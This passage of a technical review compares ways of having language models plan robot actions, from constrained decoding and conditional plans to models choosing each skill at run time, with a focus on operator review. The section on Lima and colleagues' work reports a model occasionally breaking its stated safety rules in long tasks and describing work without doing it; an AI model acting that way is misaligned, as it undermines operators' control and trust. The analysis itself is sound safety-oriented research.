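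The software then turns the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks how much of the rule the plan has satisfied. Each time the planning model proposes a step, the software checks whether the plan could still satisfy the whole formula afterwards. If not, it sets that step's probability to zero and the model chooses again. In one example, a drone has to visit landmark B before landmark A. The planning model first gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. After the software rules out A, B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16.

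The table shows the share of plans that completed the task and obeyed the rules.

| Planner | Drone tasks | Moving blocks with an arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 69.6% |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% |

SELP's planner is a small Llama 2 model that Wu, Xiong and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of example plans, so differences from GPT-4 can't be attributed to decoding alone. The comparison with the middle row isolates the effect of decoding and shows a large benefit, but the drone took about 8% longer to carry out the resulting plans.

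Some unsafe plans remained, and mistranslated commands are one likely cause. Voting raised the accuracy of translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the arm.

SELP's plans are lists of steps, so an automaton can follow their order as the model writes them. It can't do this for a conditional plan, whose rows have no order until the robot runs them. Constrained decoding could still enforce rules within a row. If the format puts the condition before the skill, the software could forbid "lower the gripper" unless the condition just written includes "the gripper is open". This would have kept the fault out of row 3 of the original drawer plan. Rules about the order of skills must be checked in the finished plan or while the robot runs.

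*SafeDec*, by Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, enforces rules during execution by filtering the actions of a trained navigation network, so it restricts the robot's movements instead of a written plan. A related project page, *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, explains why this is harder than filtering text. Software can tell from the text alone whether a word breaks a format, but to tell whether an action breaks a rule, it has to predict where the action will take the robot. SafeDec's guarantee therefore holds only if its assumptions about the robot's motion are right. The strict version enforces the rules very reliably but can reduce task success, while a softer version only makes safer actions more likely.

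Keeping rules active while the robot moves comes closer to bounding its behaviour than any plan format does. *STeP* (2026) describes another system that does this. In its tests, two methods without such explicit rules often completed the task but broke the additional requirements in the instruction.

A list of ready-made skills can even make a robot less safe. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) tested language models given a safety constraint only in words. Adding skills helped them complete more tasks, but not more safely, and GPT-6 Astra with skills was the least safe combination tested. Some versions without skills looked safer because the robot failed before it reached the obstacle. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly warns that a low safety cost may come from an attempt that ended early. Developers who report how often a robot broke the rules should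 therefore also report how often it finished the task.

### Do strict formats make the plans worse?

A strict format could improve a plan's syntax while making its content worse. Researchers have tested this mainly on maths and word puzzles. Fan asked models to solve 100 hard maths problems by reasoning freely, by writing detailed prose, or by filling in a JSON form that asked for the same information as the prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

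| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Using JSON did not change Sonnet's scores but greatly lowered those of Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the length limit, whereas GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when the limit was four times as long. On easy problems, JSON changed scores by at most four points. Stronger models can also lose accuracy with JSON when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, or seven fewer correct answers out of 133.

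Fan found that letting the models reason freely before converting the answer to JSON recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and about 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. The worst results came from forcing GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, which prevented it from reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the removal of forbidden tokens isn't to blame for such losses. They prove that, if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format allows the correct answer, constrained decoding can't make that answer less likely. Its new probability is

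P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and each Z is the share of probability on allowed tokens at that point. No Z can exceed 1, so the result is at least P(correct). In a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, six models first reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Constrained decoding in the second step raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

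The two studies are compatible because Fan changed what the prompt asked for, while Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and reasoning the same and changed only the decoding. Earlier studies that Fan reviews also had mixed results. Ray (2026) found that strict enforcement made every output valid but reduced accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

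None of these studies tested robot plans, although the choice among nine formats made a large difference to PaLM 2's plans. It is probably best to let the model reason in ordinary text and apply constrained decoding only when it writes the pairs. The chain_py format partly does this, because it puts a numbered outline before the rows. The proof doesn't help when the list lacks a skill the task needs, as in the door-knocking example, because the format then excludes every correct plan.

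### What the pairs can't express

Zentner and colleagues liken their plan to a single "switch" statement and leave more complex programs to future work. A switch statement has no memory and can't count. The plan can make the robot repeat a skill for as long as the skill's condition is true, but it can't make it repeat the skill a set number of times.

Consider the instruction "open the drawer, look inside and close it again". The drawer is closed before the robot starts and closed again when it has finished. Suppose the arm also returns to where it began. The state s is then the same at both moments, but the robot should open the drawer at the first and stay still at the second. The controller computes its action from the plan and the present state:

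action = f(plan, s)

A plan always gives the same action for the same state. If the state is the same before opening the drawer and after closing it, the robot either never opens the drawer or opens it again after closing it. Changing the plan's rows cannot fix this if every condition describes only the present.

A condition that reports the past does fix it:

| Condition | Skill |
|---|---|
| The robot has not looked inside, and the drawer is closed | Open the drawer |
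| The robot has not looked inside, and the drawer is open | Look inside |
| The robot has looked inside, and the drawer is open | Close the drawer |
| The robot has looked inside, and the drawer is closed | Stay still |

These four rows have no gap or overlap. However, the query-answering function now has to store whether the robot has looked, because it can't determine this from a single image or from the positions of objects. The plan itself still has no memory. Counting works the same way, with a condition such as "the robot has knocked fewer than three times".

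Systems that follow a sequence have this kind of memory built in, because they keep track of the current step. SELP's automaton also records which places the drone has visited. The symbolic planner in Byrd and colleagues' study may have a related limit. It failed at "pick up and set down both objects" and "move to all objects one by one", perhaps because its goals describe the final state and these requests concern what happens along the way.

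Adding memory makes it harder for a conditional plan to recover from wrong answers. If the robot wrongly records that it has looked inside, the record stays wrong until something resets it. The operator also can't tell from "the robot has looked inside" whether a look yesterday counts. A developer who allows such conditions should state in the plan when each record starts and what clears it.

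## When is a fixed plan better than a model that decides during the task?

A fixed plan prepares the robot only for situations that somebody thought of before the task started. Alternatively, the language model can choose each skill after receiving the result of the previous one. The robot can then respond to a surprise that no row of the plan covers, but the operator can't read beforehand what it will do.

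A third design combines the two. The robot follows an approved plan, stops when no condition is true, and waits for the operator to approve a new plan. The table compares the three designs for a made-up robot that opens the same drawer 1,000 times, using five skills each time. The drawer jams ten times.

| | Fixed plan | Fixed plan with renewed approval | Model chooses each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
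| Calls to the language model | 1 | 11 | At least 5,000 |
| Waits for the model in an ordinary opening | None | None | 5 |
| Response to a surprise that no row covers | Unplanned movement, or a stop | Stops until a person approves a new plan | Tries something else |
| What the operator has approved | Every condition and skill name | The same, plus each revision | The goal, the list of skills and any general rules |

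A fixed plan doesn't always take less computation to run, because something has to judge its conditions. With five conditions and 500 time steps, one attempt in Language-World requires 2,500 judgments. These take almost no computation when simple code reads the simulator. If a large vision-language model made them from camera images, they would probably take far more computation than five calls to choose a skill.

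### A reaction for every situation

Researchers argued about this choice long before language models. Classical planning programs took one starting state and one goal and produced a sequence of actions. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, gave the program only the goal. Because the course of events couldn't be predicted, the program had to specify a reaction for each anticipated situation, including sabotage. He called the result a universal plan.

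Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that such plans grow unmanageably large. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur. A universal plan must then cover 2ⁿ situations. If the robot has a actions that can each be on or off, the number of possible plans is

(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

Ginsberg imagined storing the plan as an electronic circuit of g gates, each with two inputs. At most

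16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits have that size. Each plan needs its own circuit, so the second number has to be at least as large as the first. With one action and 20 sensors, this works out at about 31,000 gates for a typical plan. With 40 sensors, it is about 15 billion.

Schoppers described a robot stacking blocks while a baby wandered about and knocked them over. Ginsberg asked what the robot should do if the baby kept moving the same block. The robot could carry both blocks at once, or someone could lock the baby in the bathroom. The best answer depends on where the baby is and even whose baby it is, so a plan based only on the blocks would miss it.

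Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied with Blockhead, a program that efficiently arranged nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem Ginsberg had considered infeasible for universal plans. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, accepted that stored reactions take up space but argued that the faster response was worth it. A later formal analysis, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, attributes the difficulty to requiring a complete universal plan to be both small and fast, since constructing one is trivial if it may be either very large or very slow.

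### How much of the objection applies to five rows

Ginsberg's calculation concerns arbitrary plans, in which any change in a sensor reading might call for a different action. The edited drawer plan, by contrast, depends on only three facts, which give eight combinations, and ignores everything else in the kitchen. Ginsberg also didn't object to planning for all the reasonably likely events, or even the vaguely likely ones. He argued that a robot with such a plan must either replan when something outside the plan happens or remain limited by its designers' decisions.

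That part of the objection applies fully to a short plan. Suppose the operator wants the robot to stop if the drawer jams, is locked, has an object on it or has a hand near it. These four facts raise the number of combinations from 8 to 128. The plan needs only four more rows, since each hazard has the same response, but each of the five original rows must also exclude all four hazards, which adds 20 parts to their conditions. The number of rows can also grow quickly if the right response depends on the combination, such as a jam with a glass on top of the drawer.

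The limit on a plan's size is also much lower than it was in 1989, because a person has to read the plan. A computer can store a million rows, and a language model could easily write a few hundred, but an operator might struggle to check 30.

### Nilsson's ordered lists

*Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) proposed a format that keeps such lists shorter. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action. The robot carries out the action for the first true condition and switches when a different condition becomes the first true one. The goal is at the top of the list and has no action. Each action below it should normally make a condition higher in the list true.

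The drawer plan could look like this in Nilsson's format:

| Order | Condition | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drawer is open | Do nothing |
| 2 | The gripper is closed and around the handle | Pull the drawer open |
| 3 | The gripper is around the handle | Close the gripper |
| 4 | The gripper is open and above the handle | Lower the gripper around the handle |
| 5 | The gripper is open | Bring the gripper above the handle |
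| 6 | Always true | Open the gripper |

No condition needs more than two facts, because each row applies only when those above it don't. The list covers every situation because its last condition is always true, and the list stops the pull once the drawer is open. An operator could add the four hazards as four rows at the top and leave the others unchanged. The format needs a controller that follows the row order, but the one Zentner and colleagues trained would mix row 6 into every movement.

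Nilsson showed that a list with these properties always reaches its goal if the robot makes no sensing or execution errors. Occasional errors only cause delays. He and his colleagues used such programs to make a mobile robot follow walls and corridors, and it coped with large sonar errors and deliberate attempts to confuse it. This robustness was a drawback for anyone checking the programs, because programs with mistakes in them sometimes still worked rather well. Nilsson thought the main limitation was the computing needed to check conditions that don't matter at the time.

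### SayCan: choosing one skill at a time

SayCan, the system in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), is an early example of a language model choosing skills during a task. For each skill on its list, the model estimates how likely the skill's name is to be a useful next step. SayCan multiplies this by the value function's estimate of the skill's chance of success:

score = P(useful, given the instruction and earlier skills) × P(success, given the present state)

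Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks the robot for help. The scores below are invented.

| Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The language model scores picking up the sponge highest, but no sponge is in view, so the robot looks for one. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text given to the language model and scores every skill again. It repeats this until "done" gets the highest score.

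The researchers tested SayCan on 101 tasks with a real robot in a kitchen. Using the estimates of success nearly doubled performance compared with versions without this link to the robot's surroundings. They had defined 551 skills but used only some of them in the study.

An operator could review SayCan's skill list beforehand but not the sequence, which depends on what the robot sees. The language model also receives only the names of earlier skills, not their results. If the robot tries to open a drawer and fails, the text still lists "open the drawer" as a completed step. To compensate, the value function has to give low scores to skills that need an open drawer.

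### A reasoning model in control

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) gave more information and more freedom to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now old. The model received a written description of the robot, its skills and its safety rules. It could request a summary of the robot's surroundings, carry out one action, check for unexpected events and then decide what to do next. Each action returned a short report of success or failure.

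The system was built for two robots. Mobipick, a wheeled robot with an arm, moved tools between tables in a real room. Valdemar, a crop-monitoring robot, was tested in simulation. Adapting the system from Mobipick to Valdemar took about a day.

Mobipick handled some difficult instructions well. In one test, it had to carry a box with a multimeter inside to another table. The robot wasn't allowed to place anything on a table it hadn't looked at, and looking while carrying the box would have tipped out the multimeter. The model had the robot inspect the destination before fetching the box. In another test, the robot had to move all the objects to one table, and it also collected a bleach bottle that the written description didn't mention.

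The failures were just as varied. The last column of the table considers whether a conditional plan would have prevented them.

| Failure | Would a fixed plan help? |
|---|---|
| The robot sometimes put objects down without checking for free space | Yes, if the condition for placing requires a recent check |
| The model checked for unexpected events irregularly, or several times in a row | Yes, because the controller checks every condition on a schedule |
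| The robot recharged to 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs | Yes, if the plan states the level |
| The robot was about to hit the table while picking up a small screwdriver | Only if the reviewer knew that it was hard to grasp |
| The model described how to do a task without doing it | Yes, because the model has no part in execution |

Lima and colleagues added a second language model to detect the last failure and tell the first model to continue. They also repeated the safety rules in several parts of the prompt, but the model still occasionally broke them during long tasks. An operator who approves such rules can therefore expect the model to follow them usually, but not always. The list of permitted actions was more reliable because the software rejected any action that wasn't on it.

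The fixed plan could even have reacted faster to some events, because Valdemar's model checked for events only between actions. If the battery ran low just after a long drive began, the robot kept moving away from its charger until the drive ended. A conditional plan with a row for a low battery would detect the problem at the next time step. Developers can avoid this delay in a model that decides at run time by making actions interruptible and monitoring events in parallel, but that takes extra engineering.

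These tests were demonstrations, and Lima and colleagues report no success rates or timings. They acknowledge that in their system each decision costs money, adds a delay and needs an internet connection.

### A jammed drawer

Combining a stored plan with new planning is also an old idea. According to Ginsberg, Nilsson suggested in 1989 that one of the actions in a universal plan could be "plan". In Nilsson's 1994 paper, the planning program extends the list when none of its conditions is true. A modern version would use a language model for the planning and require the operator's approval.

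Stopping when no condition is true may not be enough to handle a jam. In the edited drawer plan, row 5 has the robot pull whenever the gripper is closed and around the handle. Both conditions remain true when the drawer jams, so the robot keeps pulling and never asks for a new plan. Nilsson's format has the same problem.

The operator can fix this by adding a time limit to row 5: "the gripper is closed and around the handle, and the robot has pulled for less than five seconds in total". After five seconds without success, no condition is true. The controller stops the pull and sends the language model the original plan, the state of the gripper, the distance the drawer has moved and the force used. The model might keep rows 1 to 4 and replace row 5 with two rows:

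| Condition | Skill |
|---|---|
| Gripper closed and around the handle, and the robot has not pushed the drawer in since the jam | Push the drawer in |
| Gripper closed and around the handle, the robot has pushed the drawer in since the jam, and it has pulled for less than five seconds since then | Pull the drawer open |

Pushing the drawer in may free a ladle caught on the frame, but it would hurt a child whose fingers are in the gap. The new plan is worded the same in both cases, so the operator needs to look at the drawer before approving the plan. If the second pull also fails, again no condition is true and the robot stops.

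After a failed pull, a model that chose each skill during the task could receive the report and push the drawer in within seconds. This is an advantage when a ladle is jamming the drawer. But the robot would not check for fingers in the drawer before pushing unless the model decided to check or a separate safety check did so.

Releasing an emergency stop should let the robot resume moving, but the robot also has to wait until someone approves what comes next, even if that is the old plan. When Mobipick was about to hit the table, the user pressed the emergency stop. The model waited correctly, but after the user released the stop, it tried to pick up the same screwdriver again. The user had to intervene a second time and ask for the power drill instead.

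Waiting causes fewer problems for a conditional plan than for a list of steps. Gao and colleagues note that a target can become outdated while a robot is still computing its next action, and human approval takes longer than most computation. If someone frees the drawer while the robot waits for approval, a list may still begin with a step that no longer makes sense. A conditional plan checks the current state when it restarts, though the operator should still see a recent image.

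A robot doesn't always have to stand idle while an operator reviews its plan. In *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior* (McDermott, 1992), the simulated robot starts with a default plan for quick reactions while a planner tries to improve it. A robot with an inefficient but safe plan could likewise keep working until the operator approves a better one.

### How often should the robot ask?

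Suppose the robot opens 200 drawers a day, using five skills for each, and 1% of the drawers jam. If it asked an operator to approve every skill, it would make 1,000 requests a day. At ten seconds each, these would take almost three hours, and nearly all would concern ordinary movements. If it asked only after a jam, the operator would get two requests a day and could spend several minutes on each.

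*Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about repeated approval. Four of the researchers directed a virtual household robot with typed commands. A language model turned each command into a sequence of actions, and the robot asked whether the sequence was right. The users could press Enter to approve it or type a corrected version. The software also paused after every action so they could interrupt.

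Users corrected 20% of the plans. When the researchers later checked the plans that followed an interruption or failure partway through a task, they found errors that the users had missed. The users had trained on ten tasks and knew that finding errors was part of their job. The study doesn't show how many errors they missed or whether they became less careful as the requests continued.

New plans written partway through a task may also need more careful review than the first one. Stoyanchev and colleagues later tested GPT-5 mini on the recorded commands and counted a plan as correct only if every action and object matched the reference. The model's plans were correct for 74% of new commands given after a task had succeeded, 50% of those given when the user had interrupted a task that was going well, and 42% of those given when an action had failed partway through. The last two figures come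 from fewer than 40 commands each, and larger models may do better.

The researchers let the model write "continue" instead of copying the remaining steps, which software then filled in from the old plan. Without this option, accuracy fell from 50% to 24% after interruptions and from 42% to 33% after failures. A system for conditional plans could similarly let the language model change only some rows and leave the others exactly as they were. The operator could then concentrate on the changes, as long as the software also checked how the new rows fit with the old ones.

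The operator could save an approved response to a jam so that the robot doesn't have to ask again. The robot would ask less often over time, but the plan would get longer. Nilsson suggested tracking how often the robot uses each part of a plan and deleting those it seldom uses. Deleting safety rules this way would be risky, because a row that stops the arm when the robot detects a hand might go unused for years and still be the most important in the plan.

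Researchers who test reviewers with planted faults could also vary how often the robot asks for approval, to find out when reviewers start approving by routine. Measuring reading times would help too, since an operator who approves ten rows in one second can't have read them.

### Repeated tasks and open-ended ones

A fixed plan is most useful when a robot repeats a task in a known setting, such as opening the same model of drawer in a laboratory. Spending a day reviewing and simulating the plan is worthwhile if the robot will use it a thousand times. Few surprises are likely, and the robot can react to them without waiting for a language model. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, considered it acceptable for a robot to do simple tasks in carefully engineered settings without checking whether its actions had worked. A conditional plan does include these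 checks, so it can also handle somewhat less orderly settings.

Run-time decisions make more sense when the task isn't clear at the start. "Clear everything off the tables" may involve objects that nobody listed, and the right order may depend on what the robot finds. Reviewing a plan for a one-time errand can also take longer than the errand. In one of Lima and colleagues' tests, a user without expert knowledge asked Valdemar to demonstrate a scan. It charged its battery, drove to a plant, scanned it and returned, explaining each part as it went. The case for run-time decisions is strongest when mistakes are easy to undo, such as taking the wrong tool to a table, and weaker when they can't be undone, such as mixing the wrong chemicals.

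The studies discussed here don't show how large either advantage is. Lima and colleagues didn't test a fixed plan on the same tasks, and Zentner and colleagues didn't test a language model that chose each skill. In the closest comparison, Hong and colleagues' pouring robot succeeded more often with a fixed order of actions than when the model chose the order. That result favours fixed plans for a familiar kind of task, but all the tasks involved pouring, and engineers had designed the fixed order for pouring.

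A fair test would give all three designs the same robot, skills and sensors. It would include ordinary runs, runs with surprises the plan covers, and runs with surprises it doesn't cover, such as a jam or an unfamiliar object. Besides success, time and cost, researchers should count actions the operator hadn't approved and would have rejected. Otherwise, a robot that freed a jammed drawer by pushing it in would score the same whether or not anyone had checked that no fingers were in the way.
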